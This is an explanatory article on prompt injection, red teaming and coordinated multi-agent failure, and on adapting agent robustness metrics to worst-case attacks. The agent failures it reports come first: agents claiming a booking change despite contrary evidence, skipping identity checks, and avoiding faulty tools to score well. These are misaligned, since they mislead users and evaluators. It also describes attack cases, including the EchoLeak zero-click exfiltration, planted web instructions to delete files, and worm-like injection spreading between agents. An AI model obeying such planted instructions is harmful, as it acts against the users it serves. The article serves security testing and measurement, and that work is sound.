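# Prompt injection and coordinated-agent failure as security tests: extending robustness measurement to adversaries

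## What prompt injection, red teaming and multi-agent systems are

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools such as email, a browser or a database. An attacker can make an agent send a message, delete a file or pay a bill, as well as write something wrong. Developers use red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission, to find such weaknesses before real attackers do. This is harder in multi-agent systems, where several agents divide a task and pass messages or share memory, because a problem in one agent can spread to the others.

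Most robustness measures for agents compare the success rate under accidental disturbances, such as a failed tool call or a rephrased request, with the rate without them. Unlike these accidents, attackers look for weak points.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. The program first gives the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. The model writes either an answer or a tool call, such as a request to open a file. The program carries out any tool call and appends the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next step, until it produces a final answer or the program reaches a step limit.

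The developer's rules, the user's request and every file or web page the tools return reach the model in a single stream. Developers can label the parts and train a model to give some of them priority, but the model respects the labels only because of its training, and it sometimes fails to. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes this weakness to the way models predict the next token from all the text so far, a process in which nothing separates instructions from data.

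Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. The assistant calls its mail tool and gets back four ordinary messages and a newsletter from a garden shop. Near the end of the newsletter, a sentence addressed to AI assistants asks that any summary put the newsletter first and call it urgent. The program pastes all five messages into the model's input after the user's request. The user wants the newsletter summarised, but the sentence is worded as a request, and the model has been trained to carry out requests. If the model treats the sentence as content, it summarises the newsletter like any other message and may mention that it contains a line for AI assistants. If it treats the sentence as an instruction, it puts the newsletter first and calls it urgent. The user never saw the sentence and has little reason to suspect anything.

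This assistant can only read and summarise, so the harm is limited to a misplaced newsletter. If it also had a tool that sends mail, a sentence in the same place could make it send a message in the user's name. David C therefore advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The garden shop used indirect prompt injection, planting the instruction in content that the model would read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre makes the same distinction. The victim largely depends on the type of attack. A direct attacker is a user of the system and usually harms the business that runs it. Indirect injection harms a user who made an innocent request, and the attacker is often a stranger.

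Jailbreaking is getting a model to produce content it should refuse, such as help with a crime. Many writers don't distinguish it from direct injection; a 2026 post by Google's security staff, for example, describes direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot. One prompt can do both, since a typed instruction that overrides an application's rules may also ask for forbidden content, but they are different failures. The garden shop asked for nothing that a model should refuse, because putting the newsletter at the top would have been correct if the user had wanted it there. A model can therefore refuse every dangerous request in a test and still follow the shop's instruction. Testers can identify jailbreaking from the content of the answer alone, but to identify injection they also have to check who gave the instruction.

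*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, received a passage to translate into French and instead followed an instruction in the passage to write a particular phrase. Willison named the problem by analogy with SQL injection, an old flaw in which a website visitor types database commands into a form and a poorly written program pastes them into its own query. Developers were building GPT-3 applications the same way, by joining their instructions to whatever the user had typed. Within days, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and users got it to produce nonsense and threats.

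Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data. Willison hoped for an equivalent for prompt injection, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current models. David C goes further and calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because it leads security staff to expect a complete fix. He prefers to compare prompt injection to the older "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into using privileges that they lack themselves. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so designers can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack without ever ruling it out. This is an expert judgement about current models, not a proof, and he says only that there is a good chance it holds.

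Early injections mostly involved people attacking a chatbot they were using themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that once a model retrieves outside material, someone other than the user can attack it. Willison credits them with the term "indirect prompt injection". They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. An attacker could leave instructions on a web page or in a code repository for a model to retrieve, send them by email, or trick users into pasting them. Possible aims included data theft, fraud, false summaries and making the assistant unusable. Such demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often it does, which has to be measured.

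### From the laboratory to deployed products

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. The security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. An outside attacker could send an employee one email, and if Copilot later used that email to answer the employee's question, the attacker's server could receive internal data. The employee did not have to click on anything. Goldman (2025), who broke the story in *Fortune*, called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

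The repair took about five months. Microsoft rolled out a first fix in April, but according to The Decoder, new problems surfaced in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May and the public disclosure to 11 June. Copilot already had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the email got past it and several other safeguards, so having a defence in place had been little evidence that the product was secure.

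The public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) gives two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. In both assessments, the attacker needs no account and no action by the user, and the loss of confidentiality is rated high. They differ on whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component and whether the attacker could also alter data. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists no exploitation in the same record.

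Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first case of prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system. Nobody is known to have used it against a customer, so "weaponized" better describes a working exploit built by researchers than an actual theft. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes all of these attacks to the "lethal trifecta", his term for combining access to private data, exposure to text from attackers and a channel for sending data out in one system.

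Google's April 2026 post examines how people other than security researchers use prompt injection. Google staff searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. They matched pages against popular injection phrases, had Google's model Gemini classify the intent of each suspicious passage, and then reviewed the results by hand. They needed this filtering because most of the raw matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

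Many of the real attempts were pranks, such as hidden instructions for visiting assistants to change their tone. Other site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context or to promote their business over competitors, and some wanted to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of attempts aimed to steal data, and several contained commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Google judged these malicious attempts crude and found no significant use of the advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

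Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32 per cent. The post gives no counts, so the rise may be from a very small base. The search also left out most social media and could miss injections with unusual wording. Finding an instruction on a page does not show that any agent followed it. Google's results still show that planted instructions are now part of the ordinary web, and that many come from people who would not think of themselves as attackers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise includes site owners and contributors, as well as adversaries, among those who can embed instructions in a page.

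Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not something "you 'solve' and move on" from, because the models and the content they read are changing fast. A test result from one month may not hold for the next.

### Red teaming

The practice of attacking one's own side to learn from it comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems.

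The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack in order to improve an organisation's security. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) contrasts red teaming with penetration testing, in which experts try to find holes in a computer system. A red team instead starts from a model of an adversary and maps the weak points that such an adversary could use. The paper also proposes that anyone planning an exercise should state what is under test, the threat model (what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and how many tries the attacker has) and what counts as success.

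The term "red teaming" has widened with language models. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that it often still refers to the security of the model, but increasingly also to provoking the model into undesired or incorrect responses, which is closer to jailbreaking. Majumdar and colleagues object that current practice focuses on the model and neglects the system around it. Their objection matters for prompt injection. EchoLeak depended on Copilot having access to internal files and reading mail from strangers, so a red team that only chatted with the underlying model could not have found it. The field also lacks agreement on what an exercise should cover and how to assess one, so two products that "passed red teaming" may have undergone very different tests.

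### Several agents together

In a common type of multi-agent system, one agent, the orchestrator, receives the user's request, splits it into parts and assigns them to worker agents. Each worker has its own loop and often its own tools. The workers send their results to the orchestrator as messages or write them to a shared memory, which holds notes or files that the other agents can read. For a weekly sales report, one worker might read the mail, another query the database and a third write the text. The orchestrator would then check the draft and send it out.

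Every message and every entry in the shared memory arrives in the receiving agent's stream of text, just as the newsletter arrived in the assistant's. Agents therefore affect one another through the same channel that an attacker uses. A coordinated-agent failure results from the interaction of several agents, whether or not they share an intention. The term covers four kinds of failure.

In a breakdown, the division of work goes wrong. The orchestrator may leave a condition out of its instructions, two workers may each wait for the other, or a result may go unchecked because each agent's instructions leave the check to another. The report can be wrong or never get finished even if every agent does its part well.

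A shared error arises when several agents make or adopt the same mistake. For example, if the database worker stores a sales figure in the wrong currency, the writer copies it, and the orchestrator finds that the draft matches the memory. Workers that run on the same underlying model may also make the same mistake without communicating. In either case, the agents' agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness than it appears.

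A spreading attack begins with an injection in something that one agent reads. When the mail worker follows a planted instruction, it becomes a compromised agent, meaning one that acts on the attacker's behalf, and its messages carry the attack to agents that never read the original email. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues compared injections that spread this way to computer worms and noted that a model could write an injection into a memory that other applications share.

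Joint unauthorised action occurs when several agents together do something that nobody with authority approved, even though each step may look permissible. For example, one agent might be allowed to read the payroll but not to send email outside the company, while another can send external email but has no access to the payroll. If the first writes salaries into shared memory and the second attaches them to an outgoing report, together they have done what the designer separated their permissions to prevent. An attacker can cause this, but it can also happen when both agents are only trying to finish the report.

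## How robustness to accidental disturbance is measured

A test of robustness to accidents runs the same tasks twice, once normally and once with a disturbance. A search tool might time out, a database might return its columns in a new order, or a user might phrase a request carelessly.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out a framework for measuring how reliable agents are. They studied how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns. An agent is consistent if it gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, each time it repeats a task. It is robust if its performance holds up when conditions change, and predictable if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. It is safe, in their narrow sense, if its failures do little damage. They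 divide these four dimensions into twelve metrics and try to keep them all separate from accuracy, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

### The robustness ratio

Three of the twelve metrics measure robustness: one for faults in tools, one for changes in the environment and one for paraphrased requests. They share a single formula. The tester first runs every task under normal conditions and records the success rate, Acc₀, then runs the tasks again with the disturbance. For faults, the ratio is:

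R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

The other two ratios replace Acc_fault with the success rate under changed formats or under paraphrases. Rabanser and colleagues average the three to get an overall robustness score.

Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 76 when its tools sometimes fail. The ratio of these success rates is 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95, so the agent keeps 95 per cent of its normal performance. A weaker agent that drops from 40 tasks to 38 also scores 0.95, because the ratio is meant to measure sensitivity to faults, not general ability. Anyone choosing between the two agents still needs the success rates, because the second agent fails most of its tasks in either condition.

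The ratio is capped at 1 to handle agents that do better under disturbance. If the first agent completed 82 tasks under faults, the uncapped ratio would be 1.025, but the improvement would more likely be due to chance than to broken tools. Because the cap lowers ratios above 1 and leaves those below 1 unchanged, an agent unaffected by faults will score slightly below 1 on average.

Totals can also hide changes in individual tasks. A fall from 80 completed tasks to 76 could mean that the agent lost four, or that it lost ten and gained six others. The ratio is the same in both cases, but the agent is much less stable in the second. To tell them apart, the tester has to compare each task's result with and without the disturbance.

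### Producing the disturbances

Testers produce tool failures by fault injection, the deliberate introduction of errors to see how a system responds. Engineers used it on hardware and ordinary software long before language models existed. To test an agent, the tester puts a small program called a wrapper between the agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool, the wrapper either passes the call on or causes a failure, such as an error message or a damaged result. It can also log every failure, so the tester knows which runs had one.

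Rabanser and colleagues set their wrapper to trigger a fault on each call with probability 0.2. About 30 per cent of the faults are timeouts, 25 per cent are server errors, 20 per cent are refusals because the agent has sent too many requests, and 15 per cent are network failures. In the remaining 10 per cent, the tool returns data that is incomplete, malformed or empty.

The environment test changes the format of information but not its content. In an airline task, a field called "flight_number" might become "flightNumber", and a departure time of 14:00:00 might become 2:00 PM. The test also renames some of the inputs that tools expect, then translates the agent's calls back before carrying them out, so the underlying database works as before. The test has three levels of intensity, and the reported results use the middle one. In the tests based on general questions, this level also alters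 the question, for instance by adding "please" and rewriting the date, so it overlaps somewhat with the paraphrase test.

For the prompt test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of every task. The main results use a "naturalistic" style that imitates hurried typing, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. In tasks with a simulated customer, the customer also uses this style in later messages.

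Paraphrases are a fair test only if they preserve the task. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, which saves the agent a step. The protocol instructs GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the only filtering it describes afterwards removes formatting debris and very short outputs. Some of the variation in prompt scores may therefore come from changes in difficulty as well as wording.

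### What the fifteen models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated customer, changing bookings or issuing refunds in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

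Each task was run five times to measure consistency. Where a model allowed it, the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, was set to zero. Results still varied between runs, partly because of small numerical differences in how servers process requests.

Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench for robustness to faults and environment changes, and their scores on GAIA were also high. The models differed much more in their robustness to paraphrasing. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench offers so few valid actions that a slight misreading often does no harm, whereas on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different web search, and the error can then grow.

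They find it counterintuitive that models cope with real technical failures but struggle with a rephrased question. The design of the fault test may explain part of this. In the published pseudocode, each call has a 20 per cent chance of failing, and the wrapper retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of recovery. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens on about 2 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021). An agent that makes ten calls would therefore meet at least one fault in about 19 per cent of runs, compared with 89 per cent without the wrapper's retries. However, the accompanying text describes the retries as the agent's own, so the experiments may have worked differently from the pseudocode.

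Much harsher faults give a very different result. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* on real problem reports about tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public software projects and used a language model to classify the failures. Of the resulting faults, 91 per cent are permanent, meaning that the tool keeps failing until someone repairs it. Another 8 per cent are intermittent, coming and going in bursts, and fewer than 1 per cent are transient, meaning that a single retry can fix them.

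They then ran two open-weight models in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. The average task-completion score, which a language model assigned, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, so the agents kept 40 per cent of their normal score. The larger model kept no more of its normal score than the smaller one, proportionally. Most runs still reached an answer, and the most common outcome was a finished task of much lower quality.

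These results don't contradict the high scores that Rabanser and colleagues found, because the models, tasks and scoring all differ. Iannillo and colleagues also call their mix of faults a stress test, since people are more likely to report persistent, reproducible faults. A permanent fault may make a task impossible, and the best an agent can then do is report that the tool is broken. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that abstaining or asking a human should count as reliable behaviour when a system can't support a conclusion. A simple success rate counts both as failures. A fault score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which faults the tester injected, how long they lasted and what counted as success.

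Agents can also get a good score by avoiding the faulty tools. In 27 of the 450 runs with fault injection, Iannillo and colleagues found plausible answers with little sign of proper tool use, and in 17 of those the agent had called no tools, so no fault could occur. Altogether, the agent encountered no fault in 55 runs. When these runs are excluded, the task-completion score falls by 67 per cent instead of 60 per cent.

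### Repeated success and the reliability surface

An agent with a success rate of 80 per cent may still fail a particular task on some attempts. To measure this consistency, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. An older metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, so it tends to rise as k grows, while pass^k tends to fall. When the benchmark was published, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25 per cent.

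Two agents can both average 80 per cent but have very different pass^8 scores. If the first always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks and fails the other 20, its pass^8 is 80 per cent. If the second has an 80 per cent chance of completing each task on every attempt, its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. The first agent's owner can learn which tasks not to give it, but the second agent could fail on any task.

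Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in everyday service tasks, uses this formula for a task where c of n runs succeed:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, and this method overestimates the true value on average. The tester repeats the calculation for every task and takes the mean.

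*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines pass^k with rewording and fault injection. It borrows from chaos engineering, in which Netflix's engineers deliberately caused failures in their live services to check that the services would keep working. The paper defines a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), as the average pass^k across tasks at rewording level ε and fault level λ.

The first axis, k, is the number of attempts that must all succeed. The second, ε, sets how much the instruction changes. At 0 the instruction is the original, at 0.1 it has synonyms, new date formats and reordered details, and 0.2 adds irrelevant information, corrections partway through and fuller paraphrases. The third, λ, sets how often tools fail, and at 0.2 between 15 and 20 per cent of calls fail. R(1, 0, 0) is the ordinary success rate, while R(8, 0.2, 0.2) is the chance of eight successes in a row with reworded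 instructions and unreliable tools.

The surface can show combined effects that separate ratios miss. If an agent keeps 95 per cent of its performance under faults and 91 per cent under rewording, multiplying the two gives an estimate of about 86 per cent under both. The real figure could be lower if an agent that has partly misunderstood a request is also worse at recovering from an error, so a tester has to apply both disturbances together to measure it.

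Gupta judges success by the final state of the simulated system. If the task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob, the program checks that Bob has a confirmed seat on that flight, whatever steps the agent took. Reworded instructions count as equivalent if they should lead to the same final state.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, succeeded 96.9 per cent of the time with the original instructions and 88.1 per cent with instructions reworded at ε = 0.2. GPT-4o's final rate was similar, at 88.8 per cent. The abstract presents the Gemini figures as single-run success rates, but a graph caption labels the 96.9 per cent as pass^2. They are probably single-run rates, because they match 155 and 141 successes in the 160 Gemini runs at each level of ε, but not a whole number of the 80 pairs that pass^2 would need. The 160 runs include some with fault injection, so even the higher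 figure isn't an undisturbed baseline. Dividing 88.1 by 96.9 gives a ratio of 0.91 for rewording.

Gupta's wrapper, unlike the one in Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, passes error messages straight to the agent, which has to decide whether to try again. Agents using ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Agents using Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reviews its mistakes, recovered from 35 of 52. Performance fell by 7.5 per cent for ReAct and 10 per cent for Reflexion.

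Gupta's study is small. It covers two models that were already old by 2026 and 20 tasks in simulated settings, and it does not go beyond k = 2. With three levels of rewording and two of faults, it measures six points on the surface. A separate comparison of fault types found that rate limits did the most damage, but each type had only 80 runs, and the best and worst results differed by four runs. The study's definition of the surface is more useful than its estimate of how reliable current agents are.

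### What a successful run can leave out

In the earlier example, the agent completed 80 of 100 tasks under normal conditions and 76 under faults, for a ratio of 0.95. Suppose that in ten of those 76 runs it also copied a private file to a public folder. The ratio is still 0.95, because all 76 users got what they asked for. If the tester counted those ten runs as failures, and no leaks occurred under normal conditions, the ratio would fall to 66 / 80, or 0.825.

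Rabanser and colleagues could detect the leaks with their separate safety score, but not with their robustness ratios. They describe a similar case in which an airline agent correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check. The caller happens to own the account, so nothing goes wrong, but someone who guessed a booking reference could exploit the same omission.

Pan and colleagues, who approach AI from reliability engineering, want the definition of failure to include unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. They recommend recording each run in full, and counting repeated attempts as successful only if every one leaves the system in the correct state without side effects. Under this rule, the ten leaks would lower pass^k as well as the robustness ratio.

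Accident tests can also record effects on security and alignment. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment that imitates memory errors by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen weight, one of the numbers that make up a model. Its 6,814 runs include tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents in security-sensitive settings. Although the test has no attacker, the researchers score security and alignment effects separately from whether the agent gets the task right.

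The final result also gives little information about why an agent failed. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies faults that the agent can't see at first. In one, an airline tool reports that it has changed a booking when it hasn't. One agent tells the customer that the booking was changed and checks it only afterwards. Another checks first, sees the old flight and still tells the customer that it was changed. Both runs count as failures, but only the second agent ignored evidence it already had.

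He and colleagues analysed 1,191 runs with faults like this. In 44 of them, the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used that information in 17 of these runs, and afterwards in the other 27. A tester who reported that the agent ignored the evidence in all 44 would have misdescribed most of them. To avoid this mistake, testers need a record of what the agent had read at each step.

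### Attackers and groups of agents

Rabanser and colleagues limit their work to "natural variation and incidental faults" and explicitly exclude adversarial attacks, as do Iannillo and colleagues. An agent could therefore score 1 on all three robustness ratios and still obey every instruction that a stranger plants in its mail. The three tests don't cover the garden shop's newsletter, because when it arrives the mail tool works, the message has its usual format and the user's request is worded as usual.

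Some writers treat resistance to attacks as a further kind of robustness. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, reproduces the three ratios and lists adversarial robustness as a fourth type, but doesn't give it a ratio of the same form. For prompt injection, it refers to metrics that measure how often the attacker and the user each succeed. Pan and colleagues include attacks in the same testing programme as accidental errors, and ask developers to state which adversarial conditions a claim of reliability covers.

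In their research agenda, Rabanser and colleagues ask which attacks matter for agents and how each relates to the four dimensions. They name prompt injection, malicious tools, poisoned data and social engineering. In their view, prompt injection affects all four dimensions, because an agent may behave differently under attack, respond too readily to hostile text, fail to notice that anything is wrong, and do unlimited harm if the attack works. They regard threat models for agents as an open problem because an attacker can work through tools, memory and long conversations as well as a single prompt.

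Filtering inputs, restricting what an agent can reach and checking its actions a second time may all reduce attacks, but they may stop the agent from doing useful work. Rabanser and colleagues also call for measurements of this trade-off, and suggest that several light defences together might do better than one heavy one.

For multi-agent systems, the agenda begins with errors that one agent passes to the next. It proposes tracing these errors back through the chain to find where they grow and where another agent catches them.

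How much majority voting improves accuracy depends on how much the agents' mistakes overlap. If three agents are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 97.2 per cent of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 90 per cent when they always make the same mistakes. Language models often share training data, so Rabanser and colleagues expect their errors to overlap, and they ask how to measure the real diversity of a group. They suggest starting from Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about when majority votes become more accurate as a group grows, but it would need extending to agents that delegate work or pass it along a chain.

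The agenda also includes the question of how to assign responsibility when a group of agents produces a harmful result. A robustness ratio for the whole group would show that performance had dropped, but not which agent introduced the error or which ones could have stopped it.

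## What changes when an attacker chooses the disturbance

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents with random tool faults, but an attacker can choose the disturbance. Someone who wants an email assistant to forward a private file can write dozens of messages, drop the ones that fail and keep using one that works. The assistant's response to a typical message then matters little, because the attacker needs only one success.

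### From an average to a minimum

Let s(t, d) be the probability that an agent completes task t under disturbance d without doing what an attacker wants. With no disturbance, this probability is s(t, 0). To test for accidents, the tester chooses a distribution D, for example one in which each tool call fails with probability 0.2, and averages over the disturbances it produces:

R_avg = mean_t E_{d~D}[s(t, d)] / mean_t s(t, 0)

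Here mean_t is the average over all tasks, and E_{d~D} is the average over disturbances from D. Apart from the cap at 1, this is the robustness ratio in a more general notation. For attacks, the average over disturbances gives way to a minimum:

R_worst = mean_t min_{a∈A(t)} s(t, a) / mean_t s(t, 0)

A(t) is the set of attacks on task t that the threat model allows and the attacker can find within the attack budget. The ratio comes from Rabanser and colleagues, and the minimum from research on image classifiers. The combination is new here and is not an established metric.

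Suppose an agent always completes a task when nobody interferes, and a tester has 1,000 injections to try on it. Ten of them always succeed and the other 990 always fail. The mean attack success rate over the injections is 1 per cent, so treating them as random accidents would give an R_avg of 0.99. R_worst is zero, because an attacker who has one of the ten always succeeds. An attacker who has to find one first, and tries the injections in random order, has about a 65 per cent chance of doing so within 100 tries.

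R_worst takes the minimum for each task before averaging, because an attacker can choose a different injection for each task. If one injection works only on the first of two tasks and another works only on the second, each succeeds 50 per cent of the time, but an attacker who picks the right one for each task succeeds on both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends the same order for images, finding the best attack on each image and then averaging.

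Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent could still get a good average. But their safety score still describes ordinary use, where nobody is deliberately trying to trigger those catastrophes.

### Origins in image classification

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker designs to make a machine learning system fail. With images, the attacker usually changes the pixels slightly, so that a person still sees the same object but the classifier gives the wrong answer.

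*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats defence as two nested problems, a type of formulation it traces to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner problem is to find the change to each image that causes the largest error. The outer problem is to find model parameters that keep this error small. It also notes that the inner problem gives a measure of robustness. A researcher must first specify an attack model, which defines the changes the attacker may make.

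Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write the measure as:

worst-case loss = E_(x,y)[ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with dist(x, x′) < ε ]

In this formula, x is an image, y is its correct label, f(x′) is the classifier's answer for the altered image x′, and L is the size of the error. The attacker may use any altered image within distance ε of the original, so ε corresponds to the budget. The classifier's largest error corresponds to the agent's smallest chance of success in R_worst.

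A few hundred or a few thousand random inputs are often enough to estimate an average, but random sampling is a poor way to find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A test with a million random inputs has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure. Such a rate may be acceptable for accidents. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. But an attacker who finds an input that causes a failure can use it every time.

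Prompt injection has no natural equivalent of ε, the limit on how far an attacker can change an input. A newsletter with a planted instruction doesn't have to resemble the original, and two sentences that differ by one word can have very different effects. Carlini and colleagues note a similar problem with malicious software, where the attacker can change the program freely as long as it still does its damage. A test of prompt injection has to limit the attacker in other ways, such as by restricting which text they can write and how many times they can try.

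### What a threat model has to fix

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to disprove. For an agent that reads outside text, a tester has to specify the attacker's goal, entry point, knowledge and budget, and whether the attack has to stay hidden.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. Getting an assistant to do something odd is easier than getting it to send a particular file to a particular address. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), the attacker wants a tool call that is unrelated to the user's task and usually harmless. In one scenario, the user books a tutor and the attacker tries to make the agent record someone's blood pressure. A model might refuse a malicious instruction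 only because it recognises the harm, so a harmless goal better tests whether it follows planted instructions at all.

The entry point is the text that the attacker controls. An attacker who can only post a product review has fewer options than one who can edit a whole web page. A threat model with the wrong entry point can miss a flaw such as EchoLeak.

An attacker's knowledge includes what they can learn about the agent, its tools and its defences. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep some information secret, such as an encryption key, but should be able to replace it easily if it leaks. By this standard, a test in which the attacker doesn't know about a defence gives little evidence that the defence will last.

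The budget limits the number of attempts or the computing effort. Testers also need to say what the attacker sees after each attempt, because a hundred attempts help an attacker much less without feedback than when the attacker can read the agent's reply after each one.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which participants had to make an agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also keep its final reply from revealing what had happened. The competition required concealment because users tend to read only the reply. This requirement makes the attack harder, so success rates with and without it aren't comparable.

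| What the threat model fixes | Dziemian and colleagues | Kurakin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A harmful action related to the user's task | A tool call unrelated to the user's task, usually harmless |
| Entry point | A fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or file | The result of the last tool call |
| Knowledge | The conversation so far, the exact target action and the tools already used | The agent's response to each attempt, in most tests without its reasoning |
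| Budget | About 272,000 attempts by 464 people in total | Up to 320 attempts per scenario |
| Concealment | Required | Not required |

In both threat models, the attacker knows more than a stranger usually would. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would first have to find out details such as the names of the agent's tools. A success rate from their competition therefore does not estimate how often attacks succeed in daily life.

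### Which layer a test attacks

An attacker can also choose which part of the system to attack. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent, divides an agent's weak points into four layers and matches each with a kind of test.

The infrastructure layer contains the servers and other software that run the model. A typical flaw is a model server that accepts requests from anyone on the internet. A scanner can find known flaws like this by checking the server's responses and version number against a list. The protocol and tool layer contains the programs behind the agent's tools and the descriptions of how to use them. A description can carry hidden instructions, and no fixed list covers every case, so Yang and colleagues use a language model to audit the code and descriptions.

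The agent-behaviour layer concerns what an agent does when it runs, such as whether it misuses a tool or obeys an instruction in a document. Testers can observe this only by interacting with the agent. In the model layer, testers estimate statistically how often the model complies with forbidden requests in many different disguises, and a second model usually judges the answers.

Most prompt injection tests belong to the agent-behaviour layer, but they don't all include the same parts of the agent. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers and other defences that normally surround Google's Gemini models, and ran only the single model turn after the injection. Their results describe how well the models themselves resist injections, and may understate how well a complete product would.

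For the whole system, the minimum in R_worst has to cover every layer the attacker can reach. If a model resists every injection but its mail server has no password, the attacker can still read the mail.

### Survival over repeated attempts

R_worst suits an attacker who can practise in private, perhaps on a copy of the agent, and then use the best injection once. Other attackers have to make all their attempts on the live system. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

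P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

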